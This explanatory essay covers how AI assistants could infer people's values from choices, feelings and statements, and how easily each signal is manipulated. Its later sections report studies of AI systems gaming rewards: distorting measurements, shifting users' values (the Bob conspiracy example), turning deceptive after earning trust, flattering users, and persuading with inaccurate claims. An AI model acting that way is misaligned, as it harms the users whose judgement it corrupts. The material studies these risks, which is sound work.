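The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic problem in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Survey answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" are ranked, but the survey doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose everyone in one town answers "pretty happy", while another town is split evenly between "very happy" and "not too happy". If the answers are scored 0, 1 and 2, the towns have the same average, but if "very happy" is scored 3 instead, the second town's average is higher.

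A town with more people in the top box and fewer in the bottom one is not necessarily happier on average, because people in the same box can differ in how happy they are. The "very happy" people in the other town could be so much happier than those in the first that the other town has the higher average.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve. Suppose that two towns have averages of 1.0 and 0.9 on some underlying scale, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2. The first town looks happier, but if we replaced every value x with exp(x) and moved the boundaries between the answer boxes to match, the second town would look happier, even though everyone would still tick the same box. The average of exp(x) is exp(mean + half the variance), which is 4.48 for the first town and 5.05 for the second.

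Bond and Lang showed that a rescaling like this can reverse the ranking of two groups whenever the groups differ in spread, which they nearly always do. They reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that many of these reversals occur only if people use the scale very strangely. In the example, each step up the original scale has to be worth 2.7 times as much as the step below it. If people space their answers roughly evenly, which Kaiser and Vendrik think is closer to the truth, many findings hold. Bond and Lang consider their rescalings plausible, so this part of the dispute depends on how people use rating scales, which researchers can study.

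Le-Yu Chen and colleagues suggested comparing medians. The person in the middle of a group stays in the middle however we stretch the scale, so the first town in the example keeps its lead (2.72 to 2.46). But a median doesn't show how miserable the unhappiest people are, which may be what a government most needs to know. Comparing medians also requires both groups to mean the same thing by "pretty happy".

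The problem is much smaller for an assistant with one user, because it doesn't need to compare her happiness with her neighbor's. It can ask her which of two evenings she enjoyed more, and her answer doesn't depend on how far apart the points on a scale are.

### Bernheim's objections

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, doubts that even one person's ratings can measure her welfare. He distinguishes a state of mind from the report of it. If a man is ordered at gunpoint to say that he is extremely happy, his reported happiness rises while his well-being falls. We could exclude coercion, but milder influences also matter. If a policy cut everyone's income by 5% and also spread a norm against complaining, reported happiness could rise. To decide which influences distort reports, we need some idea of how people truly feel, which is what the reports were supposed to tell us.

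People also have to invent their own scales. Suppose a woman uses 5 out of 10 for whatever is normal in her life. Over thirty years she becomes much better off, but her idea of normal rises as well, so she says 5 throughout. Even if people's lives have become far better, this would explain why average reported happiness hasn't risen along with incomes, a finding known as the Easterlin paradox.

The same idea weakens one of Kahneman and Sugden's reasons for measuring experience. Lottery winners expect to be much happier permanently, but their happiness ratings drift back toward their earlier level. Kahneman and Sugden would say that the winners failed to foresee how quickly they would adapt to the money. Bernheim points out that the winners may have forecast their feelings correctly on the scale they used before winning, and then started using a different scale.

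His other main objection is that there may be no single quantity to measure. A person has many sensations at once, and the brain may never combine them into an overall level of happiness. Asking her about her life as a whole doesn't avoid this problem, because she answers from one point in it. A woman may judge her career differently at 25 and at 50, and we can't tell from any rating which judgement should count.

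Kahneman and colleagues had already answered some of this. Loudness is as private an experience as pain, yet psychologists measure it, because people's ratings rise with the physical sound in similar ways. Kahneman and colleagues also had some direct evidence that people share a scale for pain. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated the pain every minute and the patients gave no ratings during the procedure. The observer's peak-end score correlated 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations, which would be surprising if each patient used a private scale.

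This answer works well for half an hour of pain. It is less convincing for life satisfaction over thirty years, where no observer can watch and a person has plenty of time to change what she means by a rating of 5. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues accept that the ratings depend on strong assumptions, and they want surveys to collect extra information about how each person uses the scale. They still think the ratings are worth having, because choices are incomplete evidence too.

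Bernheim says that inferring well-being from ratings is as problematic as inferring it from choices, so the criterion he developed with Rangel does neither. He offers several justifications for still relying on choice, including that it may be the best available proxy for well-being, but he admits that the case for treating clear choices as a reliable proxy rests largely on introspection. Defenders of happiness data can justify using ratings on much the same grounds.

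### What a perfect meter would settle

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record how much pleasure a person felt. If everyone wore a working one, we could see how far lottery winners get used to their money and whether Bond and Lang's second town is happier than the first, because those disagreements are about measurement.

The machine would only partly resolve Bernheim's worry about combining sensations. If it showed pride and backache as separate lines, someone would still have to decide how much backache a given amount of pride is worth. Similarly, in the cold-water experiment, the machine would confirm that the long trial hurts more in total, as everyone already agrees, but its readings wouldn't show whether a person who will remember that trial as less unpleasant has any reason to choose it.

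The machine also could not settle which city was better for the medical student who expects to be happier in Boston but ranks a hospital in Cleveland first because her husband works there. Suppose it shows that she would have been happier in Boston. On a hedonist view, Cleveland was worse for her, even if choosing it was generous. On a desire theory, it may have been better for her, because living with her husband is part of what she wants from life. Kahneman came to think that people seek satisfaction with their lives, and on that view we would have to ask whether she is satisfied with the life she chose.

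## Rules for weighing signals that conflict

The medical student's friends could have a perfect record of her pleasure and still not know whether to help her find an apartment in Boston or Cleveland. They need a rule for combining what she does, feels and says, and the right rule depends on why the three disagree.

Behavior, affect and verbal report sometimes disagree because at least one of them is misleading. A man keeps going to the same café, smiles when he gets there and tells his assistant that he doesn't much care for the place. There may be a fact about whether he values this café more than the one next door. If so, his visits, smile and remark are noisy signs of it, and better measurement would help us estimate it.

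In other cases, the signals conflict even though they are all accurate. A man on a diet enjoys sugar, craves it and thinks he shouldn't eat it, and he would agree that all three are true. Better measurement would only confirm the conflict, so someone has to arbitrate by deciding how much each attitude counts.

Software can easily treat real disagreement between people as noise in their judgements. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgements assumes that those judgements are noisy reflections of a single true reward function. When people really disagree, the training still produces one reward function, which is a compromise among them on terms that nobody chose or can easily see.

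### Every signal as a noisy choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) presents a general estimation method that treats almost anything a person does as a choice, even when nobody has listed the options. The method interprets that choice with the formula given earlier, in which better options are exponentially more likely. To add a new kind of signal, a programmer must specify what else the person could have done and what each of those options would have meant for the robot's behavior.

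Someone who presses a robot's off switch could have let it finish what it was doing. The robot should infer that she prefers it to stay where it is, and that the same plan would probably be a bad idea tomorrow too. Words work in a similar way. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving again, but a person who wanted that would have said so. Even an untrodden carpet next to a paved path is evidence of what people want, because they must have been walking around it.

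People also choose which signal to give. The woman who switched the robot off could have pushed its arm aside or told it what to change. Since she did neither, the whole plan was probably wrong, not just one movement.

To combine several signals, the method multiplies. Call the man's usual café X, and suppose the assistant starts with even odds that he values it more than the café next door. These numbers are invented:

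- He is three times as likely to choose X if he values it more, so his choice multiplies the odds by 3.
- He is twice as likely to smile there if he values it more, so his smile multiplies them by 2.
- He is four times as likely to say he doesn't care for X if he values it less, so his remark divides them by 4.

1 × 3 × 2 ÷ 4 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%, so the assistant should lean slightly toward X.

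The strength of each signal depends on b, the number in the formula that measures how closely conduct follows value. If the two cafés differ in value by 1.1, a b of 1 gives the 3 to 1 odds for his choice. His smile would need a b of about 0.63 and his remark about 1.26. A smile is barely a choice, and Jeon and colleagues don't claim that the formula fits everything, but the multiplication needs only the odds. So for estimation, how much words should count against actions depends on how reliably each tracks what he values. How easily someone else could influence each signal also matters.

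Multiplying is correct only if the signals are independent once we know what he values. Suppose X sells cinnamon buns, and a craving for them both brings him in and makes him smile at the counter. The assistant has already counted most of the craving by counting the visit, so the smile might add only 1.2 to 1:

1 × 3 × 1.2 ÷ 4 = 0.9

That is a probability of 47%, so the assistant now leans toward the other café, even though its observations haven't changed. Shared causes like this are common, and a single habit may explain all sixty of the woman's taps.

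The craving also makes the visit less reliable as evidence. If the man would have gone in for a bun whatever he thought of the café, his visit and smile tell us nothing about his opinion of it, and his remark alone lowers the probability to 20%. But a person could also value a café for its buns, and then a figure closer to 60% is right. Whether the craving is part of his values or interferes with them is a normative assumption, so it can't come from the calculation.

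In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose to model people as making sensible use of limited time and attention (resource rationality). On this view, habits are a reasonable way to avoid the effort of planning, and a decision that someone thought about for longer is better evidence of what she values. That would give more weight to the evenings when the woman leaves her charger in the kitchen than to taps that take her a second each. But a quick choice can also be excellent evidence, as when someone chooses cake over a painful death, because thinking time matters most when more thought might have changed the answer.

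Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. In the café example, one wrong assumption about buns is enough to send the man next door.

### When every attitude is real

To illustrate arbitration, suppose an assistant buys groceries for the man on a diet. It could leave biscuits on the counter, leave them there with a note about his diet, or not buy any. He eats them in the first case and resists in the second. Here are invented scores, from −10 to 10, for how much he would like, want and approve of each result.

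| Result | Liking | Wanting | Approving | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He eats the sugar | 8 | 9 | −6 | 3.7 |
| He sees it and resists | −5 | −6 | 7 | −1.3 |
| He never sees it | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |

If the assistant goes by the average, it leaves the biscuits out and he eats them. If it goes by approval alone, it adds the note, and he spends the evening resisting the biscuits. It could also rule out anything he disapproves of and use the average to choose among the remaining options, in which case it doesn't buy biscuits.

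Most people on a diet would probably prefer the last answer, which is also similar to leaving the charger in the kitchen. Following approval alone makes his evening unpleasant for one extra point. But a veto gives bad results when the judgement behind it is wrong. It would stop an assistant from helping Huck hide Jim, and it would have kept Emily in her chemistry program. The veto also depends on where approval turns negative. If it's his daughter's birthday and he gives a slice of cake an approval score of 1, the veto no longer applies and the average favors eating it. That may be the right answer, but it means a small change in one score can determine whether the veto applies.

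The average depends on the scales we choose. If we measured approval on a scale twice as wide, its scores would be −12, 14 and 12. The averages would then be 1.7, 1.0 and 4.0, and the assistant wouldn't buy biscuits. We can't tell from observing the man how many points of approval equal one point of pleasure, so whoever sets the scales partly chooses the answer. Averaging the three columns also comes close to counting his appetite twice, because people usually want what they like. The assistant did much the same when it counted both the visit and the smile.

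We could avoid the problem of scales by using only rankings and giving a person's liking, wanting and approving one vote each. The winner can then depend on the voting method, as Conitzer and colleagues show in an example with ordinary voters. Twenty-three people rank three options. Option A wins if we eliminate the option with the fewest first places and transfer its votes. Option C wins if we give two points for a first place and one for a second. Option B wins under a method based on head-to-head contests. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so this method ignores the narrowest majority, A over B.

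In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any voting rule that meets four conditions makes one voter a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. The rule must work for any set of rankings, always produce a consistent overall ranking, and put one option above another whenever every voter does. Its overall ranking of any two options must also depend only on how the voters rank those two.

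Arrow's theorem also applies when the voters are one man's attitudes. Always following his approval is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. To avoid one, the assistant has to give up another of the theorem's conditions, for example by letting its ranking of eating the biscuits and resisting them depend on whether leaving them at the shop is also an option. It could also go back to using scores, which carry more information than rankings, but then it would again have to compare the scales. When all his attitudes favor the same option, such as buying the soup, the assistant can choose it without solving this problem.

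### Letting the person set the weights

Since any fixed set of weights reflects somebody's opinion, several proposals try to make it the opinion of the person concerned.

One rule is to give a person's stated reasons priority over her choices when the two conflict. Suppose a villager votes against a local wind farm and writes that she did so because all the profits would go to a company abroad. Going by her vote alone, a program might conclude that she cares more about the view than about the climate. Her reason suggests instead that she cares about local ownership and would support a wind farm the village owned. The argument for this rule is that valuing something partly means giving it weight in decisions, so a reason that figured in her decision is closer to her values than the vote itself.

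The rule should work well when people report how much weight they gave to things they were deliberately comparing, which Morris and colleagues found they do accurately. It should work badly when people don't know what influenced them, like the shoppers who unknowingly favored the stockings on the right, or when they have something to hide, like the man on a diet, who may say he bought the biscuits in case somebody visits.

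Another proposal is to ask people for their meta-preferences about which signal to follow. The man could tell his assistant to go by his approval on weekdays and by his appetite on holidays. This improves on a designer's guess, since he knows things about himself that no designer does, and it lets him weigh the signals differently from his neighbor. But his meta-preference is also a verbal report, so it can be insincere or badly thought out, and it may depend on whether he has just eaten. If we then ask which of his meta-preferences to trust, we face Watson's objection to Frankfurt, that another layer of desires has no special authority.

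Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, raise a related objection to all attempts to correct preferences. Revealed preferences combine values with addictions, fads and social pressure. A woman who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. We can try to correct for this by consulting her meta-preferences or by asking what she would prefer with full information. But someone then has to decide what counts as full information, or which circumstances make a choice suspect, and her preferences don't settle that. This is true, but it's more a reason to state those outside judgements openly than to stop making corrections. The paper's own proposal also depends on such judgements, because it sorts legitimate values from mere tastes and addictions.

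### Using AI to help people reflect

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose that AI help the person weigh the conflicting signals. They say a person is in reflective equilibrium when she chooses as she would after carefully considering all the information she could have had at the time. They adapt the term from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgement. Someone who buys a house after carefully considering that information has chosen well by this standard, even if an unforeseeable flood ruins the house a year later.

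A person's error can be defined as the gap between what she chooses and what she would choose in reflective equilibrium. Each of the usual approaches suits a different pattern of error. Leaving people alone makes sense if the error is close to zero. Nudging them, for example by enrolling every employee in a pension plan unless they opt out, makes sense if nearly everyone errs in the same direction. Recommending what similar people chose makes sense if errors cancel out on average. None of these approaches fits when people make real mistakes and also want different things. A pension default raises savings, but one employee may make up the money by spending less on takeout, another by running up credit card debt, and a third by no longer flying home to see her aging parents.

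Their model for a better approach is Save More Tomorrow, a savings program that began with a conversation. A consultant offered to discuss retirement with 315 employees of one company, and 286 accepted. Of those who met him, 28% agreed to raise their contributions at once, 56% chose to start with their next pay raise, and 16% didn't raise them. A default would have assigned them all the same option. But the consultant influenced these results. He had learned that workers did nothing when his software recommended the maximum, so he limited his advice to an increase of 5% unless they seemed willing to save more. That was probably kind and sensible, but it means we can't treat the employees' choices as purely their own considered judgement.

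Ludwig and colleagues think software could take over much of the consultant's work by explaining options, predicting consequences and pointing out common errors. A court summons shows why explanations matter. In New York City, 47% of the people who received a summons for a low-level offense failed to appear, and the courts treated this as a choice to stay away. When researchers redesigned the form to make the time and place easy to find, the failure rate fell by 7 percentage points, so at least some of the people who missed court had not been expressing a preference. Ludwig and colleagues gave the original form to a language model, which produced a clear summary in seconds.

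They also propose a test of whether advice has worked, though they call it imperfect. After users have decided, a random sample of them are shown other framings and suggestions. People in reflective equilibrium should be less inclined to change their minds. The test would detect someone who had merely gone along with the last thing she read, but not Emily, whose plan to finish her degree survived years of reconsideration. Anyone stubborn would pass, and an assistant that had firmly persuaded its users to make the wrong choice could also score well.

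Reflection has limits even when the advice is excellent. Ludwig and colleagues use the example of a mother choosing a school to show how much better software would have to become at understanding people. She may not know what she wants, may leave out something important, or may be confident and mistaken. The man on a diet has a different problem, because he may already understand himself perfectly well. Reflection might not make his attitudes agree, but it lets him decide between them, a decision the assistant had been trying to make for him.

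### Asking before acting

The simplest rule is often to ask the person directly, but each question takes time and attention. Whether it is worth asking depends on how likely the answer is to change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a person prefers café X to café Y, and it can ask a question whose answer would either multiply or divide the odds by four. Afterwards it will be either 86% or 27% sure of X, so the answer determines which café it books. If it had started at 95%, the same question would leave it at 99% or 83%, and it would book X either way.

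Jeon and colleagues give a general version of this, in which a robot requests whichever kind of feedback is expected to be most informative, taking the person's time into account. In their simulations, the robot did best by requesting demonstrations early, when it had little information, and comparisons between two options later, to settle the details.

The assistant should ask a new question rather than repeat the old one. If it asks the man again what he thinks of the café, he will probably say the same thing for the same reason. It would learn more by asking whether he'd still go if the café stopped selling cinnamon buns, since that separates the craving from everything else about the place.

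In arbitration, when the assistant asks the man on a diet whether to buy biscuits, his answer is a decision he has a right to make, not a report of a hidden number that the assistant failed to measure. The assistant still has to choose when to ask, since he may answer one way while writing the shopping list and another with the packet open in front of him.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

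OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes faithfulness to human intent the first of five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's explanation of this value as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Within limits that OpenAI sets, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what matters to someone. But they are not conclusive, and a new part of the document covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to judge a person's intentions and preferences.

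Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on conflicts. It rejects both following instructions only literally and optimizing for immediate approval, because both fail in unforeseen cases, where a capable model could help most. It also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think. If the user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

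That last clause conflicts with one version of Ludwig and colleagues' proposal. They say that the person needn't do the reflecting herself, as long as her choice comes close to what reflection would have produced, and that software could do much of the work. OpenAI's policy allows software to gather and explain facts, but not to work out the conclusion and act on it, however accurate the prediction. The difference matters even when predictions are perfect, because people care about making some decisions themselves and because users can't check whether a prediction about their better selves was right.

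Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 has Claude balance a user's immediate desires with other considerations, including her autonomy and flourishing, and doesn't single out one main signal. It tells Claude to interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when the request is truly ambiguous. It likewise warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. More broadly, Mowshowitz reads the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue.

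The two policies probably lead to similar conduct in the case of the woman with the phone. An assistant could remind her at 12:40 that she had wanted to sleep, ask whether she still does, and accept her answer. It wouldn't lock the app just because she said at lunch that she wanted to stop. But suppose she told it at lunch to lock the app at midnight and ignore any later pleas, and then at 12:40 she told it to unlock the app. Both instructions are clear and both are hers, so treating instructions as the best signal doesn't settle which to follow, and respecting her autonomy could mean honoring either one.

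Written policies are most useful when they settle hard cases like this. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. A model's conduct can also differ from the policy. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

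### Is there a single quantity to estimate?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that much of this work starts from a false picture of people. A person's preferences are usually not basic but come from her reasons and values. She may judge a film by whether it is funny, beautiful and something her father would enjoy too, and she forms a preference only when she has to choose. They model such decisions in three steps: she evaluates the options by each of her standards, compares the standards with one another as far as she can in that setting, and then decides.

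A reward function can record that someone ranks honesty above tact, but not that she cares about honesty because it lets people trust each other. That reason indicates which white lies she would forgive in a new situation. Similarly, an assistant that averages over settings will treat a dieter's cake at his daughter's birthday as a lapse, when he may have decided that hospitality counted for more that day.

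The second step can also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, yet not find them equally good. If they were equal, a slightly larger apartment abroad would be enough to make her prefer moving, and it plainly wouldn't be. Giving each option a single number can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

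"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. It should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. We judge human professionals similarly. A good accountant, for example, doesn't do whatever her client's last remark implies, but she also doesn't make his personal decisions for him.

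One reply is that reasons can be estimated too. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that we can predict much about people we have never watched. He has no record of how Emmanuel Macron's cousin behaves around scorpions, but is confident the cousin doesn't want one in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens other things that nearly everyone values. He proposes that machines infer values from other values in this way, as well as from behavior.

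His example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot because it lowers her chances of getting the flu. A simple program would conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In his scheme, the value of an outcome to a person is its value in itself plus the difference she believes it makes to other things she values. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the shot cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.06 × 100 = 6. If she found out that she was already immune, it would be worth nothing, but an assistant that had stored only "Miriam likes vaccinations" would keep booking them.

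This answers much of the objection. Estimation is still possible, but its target is a hidden network of reasons rather than one number for each option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept something close to this. They say an AI system could in principle run their three steps in reverse, from a person's decisions back to the standards behind them. But they doubt that decisions alone would be informative enough, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned about words like "helpful". Edelman and colleagues want values stored with their justifications for similar reasons, but concede that such models are still mostly theoretical.

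The standard of a good assistant doesn't remove the need to estimate Miriam's values either, because a good assistant has to know what she cares about. The standard only determines how the assistant should use its estimates.

De Font-Reaulx leaves one conflict unresolved. If a man smokes only because he wrongly believes that it is harmless, a network of his reasons shows where he goes wrong, but not whether an assistant should buy him cigarettes. Telling him the facts seems an obvious first step. If he hears them and still wants to smoke, his false belief no longer explains the choice, and the assistant faces the same kind of problem as it does with the dieter.

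The reply also can't supply a comparison that a person hasn't made. The woman deciding whether to emigrate may have clear views about freedom and about poverty but no view on how to weigh one against the other. An assistant that reports a 55% chance that she prefers to leave would be estimating a preference she hasn't formed yet. It would help her more by finding out how severe the risk of poverty is and whether she could come back.

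## How easily each signal can be manipulated

A signal's manipulability is how easily a system can change it without serving what the person values. This is different from accuracy, because a signal can be excellent evidence when nobody is trying to influence it and nearly worthless when somebody is. For example, the woman who can't decide whether to emigrate has no settled preference, but an assistant could give her one. If its makers reward it whenever she says she is happy with its advice, it can earn that reward by answering her questions about poverty and visas, or by talking her into whichever option is easier to arrange. Choices and feelings can be manipulated in the same way.

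### Readings, passing states and values

Suppose a video company rewards its software for how much a viewer seems to enjoy each clip, based on her taps, facial expressions and ratings. The software can raise its score without finding her better clips.

A video recommender could distort the measurement of what a viewer enjoys. If a clip counts as enjoyed when it plays to the end, hiding the pause button will raise the score without changing her enjoyment. The recommender could also briefly change her mood by showing her a laughing baby just before asking for a rating. Her rating would honestly reflect her better mood, but it would be poor evidence about the clips. Or the recommender could change her values. After a year of carefully selected videos, she might care a great deal about the lives of forty strangers and no longer mind being tired.

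A second measurement will often reveal a distorted reading, and waiting until morning will usually reveal a passing state. Neither check will detect a change in values, because the readings are correct and the change lasts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where long interaction turns a system's objectives into its users' preferences.

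### When the person herself changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the assistant is trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly but is truly satisfied, and she endorses what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it at the start.

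Most value learning gives a person one fixed reward function, so it cannot represent a system that changes what the person values. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change, including through the system's actions. In their simplest example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is positive by the third showing. If it uses his opinion at the end to rate every showing, the total is positive after one.

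Using Bob's original reward function instead would protect him in this case. But if he had been a believer at the start, the system would keep him one and convert him again if he began to doubt. Using the original reward function could also make a person miserable. Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

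Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them.

| Whose ratings the system uses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converting him pays off after a few showings |
| Bob's at the end, for the whole period | Converting him pays off immediately |
| Bob's at the start | The system can stop a believer from changing his mind |
| Bob's as he would have developed without the system | The system has no reason to help him develop further |
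| Bob's at each moment, with a ban on influencing him | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| Bob's at the next moment only | Influence that works at once, such as clickbait, still pays off |
| Those of one version of Bob that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Those of every possible Bob, who must all find the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

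It is hard to tell whether a system has changed someone's values, because people's values change anyway. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe that for an individual user, who can't spend the same year both with and without a recommendation app. A company could withhold its recommendations from a random group of users and compare them with the rest, but this would reveal only an average change, not whose values had changed.

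They are also hard to judge. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which a boy hates at first and later loves, the numbers can stay the same. Most people would object to the first kind of influence and welcome the second. To justify treating them differently, we need a normative assumption about which changes are legitimate. The person's own opinion is usually among the best evidence of her values, but here the influence may have produced it.

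### Choices

One of the easiest ways to change what people choose is to make the choice for them and let them opt out. In a 2001 study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of employees participated in a large American company's retirement plan after it began enrolling new employees automatically, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up. It is unlikely that having to sign up changed how more than a third of the workforce valued retirement savings.

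Some interfaces are designed to make refusal difficult. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes how such designs take advantage of people's mental shortcuts. In 2021, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested design tricks that required no knowledge of the individual. They offered American adults a data-protection plan, which about 11% accepted on a neutral screen, 26% with mild tricks, and 42% with aggressive ones, such as making people get through several screens to refuse.

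Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people one choice at a time. In their first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and each choice produced either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The program was trained to make them favor a square the researchers had picked in advance. It had to assign exactly 25 smiley faces to each square, so it couldn't assign more to the target square.

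Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate 484 earlier players, then used that network to train the steering program. When 157 new people played, they chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% we might expect from equal rewards. The program assigned the target square's smiley faces when people were likely to pick it, and used up the other square's when people were unlikely to pick that one. An observer who saw only the choices would infer a clear preference for the target square.

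The experiment shows that a system that controls what people experience can produce a revealed preference between two squares that nobody had a reason to care about. It doesn't show that a program could change a choice people do care about, such as by persuading a vegetarian to eat steak. The participants' values probably didn't change, only their beliefs about which square paid.

In one of the other two experiments, people had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. A program that only rearranged the order of the shapes raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In the other experiment, people decided how much money to entrust to a program, which decided how much to return. A version trained to earn as much as possible repaid people generously at first, then kept more and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to equalize earnings,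 made the outcome fairer than random repayments did. The same method can therefore help people or exploit them, depending on what the program is trained to do.

Bad advice can also steer choices. *Learning to Lie* (2025) gave 25 teams an AI assistant that behaved normally for ten rounds and then tried to damage their decisions for fifteen. In those fifteen rounds, the teams scored lower than their first ten predicted. A comparison with teams whose assistant stayed honest would be stronger evidence, but the result illustrates how a record of good advice can make later bad advice more effective.

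### Feelings

Moods are easy to change briefly. Psychologists routinely do this with music, memories and films, and a 1996 review by Rainer Westermann and colleagues found that films and stories worked best. The review also found signs that some volunteers report the mood they think the experimenter wants. In those cases the experimenter has distorted the report without changing the mood. A system that relies on smiles could similarly distort its evidence by greeting people in a way that makes them smile back out of politeness.

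A system can also wait for a useful state to arise instead of causing it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they evaluate risks. A food-delivery app, for example, can send its offers at six o'clock, when many people are likely to be hungry.

Drugs can have much stronger effects, but different drugs change different states. Some Parkinson's medicines seem to increase wanting without liking, which would mislead someone who observed choices more than someone who asked about pleasure. Other drugs do produce pleasure, and someone who measured only how a person felt would have to count a dose as a success. Phone software can't administer drugs, so this route would be hard for the video app, though it might be easy for a hospital robot.

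In 2014, Adam Kramer and two colleagues reported the best-known experiment on spreading emotions online, in which Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own. The standardized effect was 0.02, far too small to notice in any one person. Even that may overstate the effect on feelings, since people might copy the tone of their friends' posts without sharing the mood. But a platform can change feeds every day for years at almost no cost, and a one-week experiment can't measure the cumulative effect.

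### Statements

The wording of a question can change people's answers without giving them a new reason to answer differently. In 1940, the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. Among people with an opinion, 54% of the first group would forbid the speeches, but 75% of the second would not allow them. Kanwal and Tran add that people's expressed preferences depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options.

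An assistant can also misquote its user, who may not notice, as the choice blindness experiments showed. Or it can flatter her, which raises the ratings she gives it. OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

Conversation can shift people's statements further. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Talking with GPT-4.5 moved their ratings by 10.5 points relative to a control group, while reading a 200-word message it had written moved them by about 7. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42% of the original effect.

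Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system using the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition. The inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

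Voting intentions seem harder to change. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin, David Rand and others before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that a conversation of about six minutes changed support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them wary.

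AI is now better than humans at persuading people, at least in text. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can produce. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate test, AI raised over three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers.

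None of these figures directly measures manipulation, because a person may change her mind for good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers evidence that a person can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens her ability to reason. If someone comes to support a policy after learning true facts about it, her new statement is probably better evidence of her values than the old one, but it may be worse if a third of the claims she was given were false.

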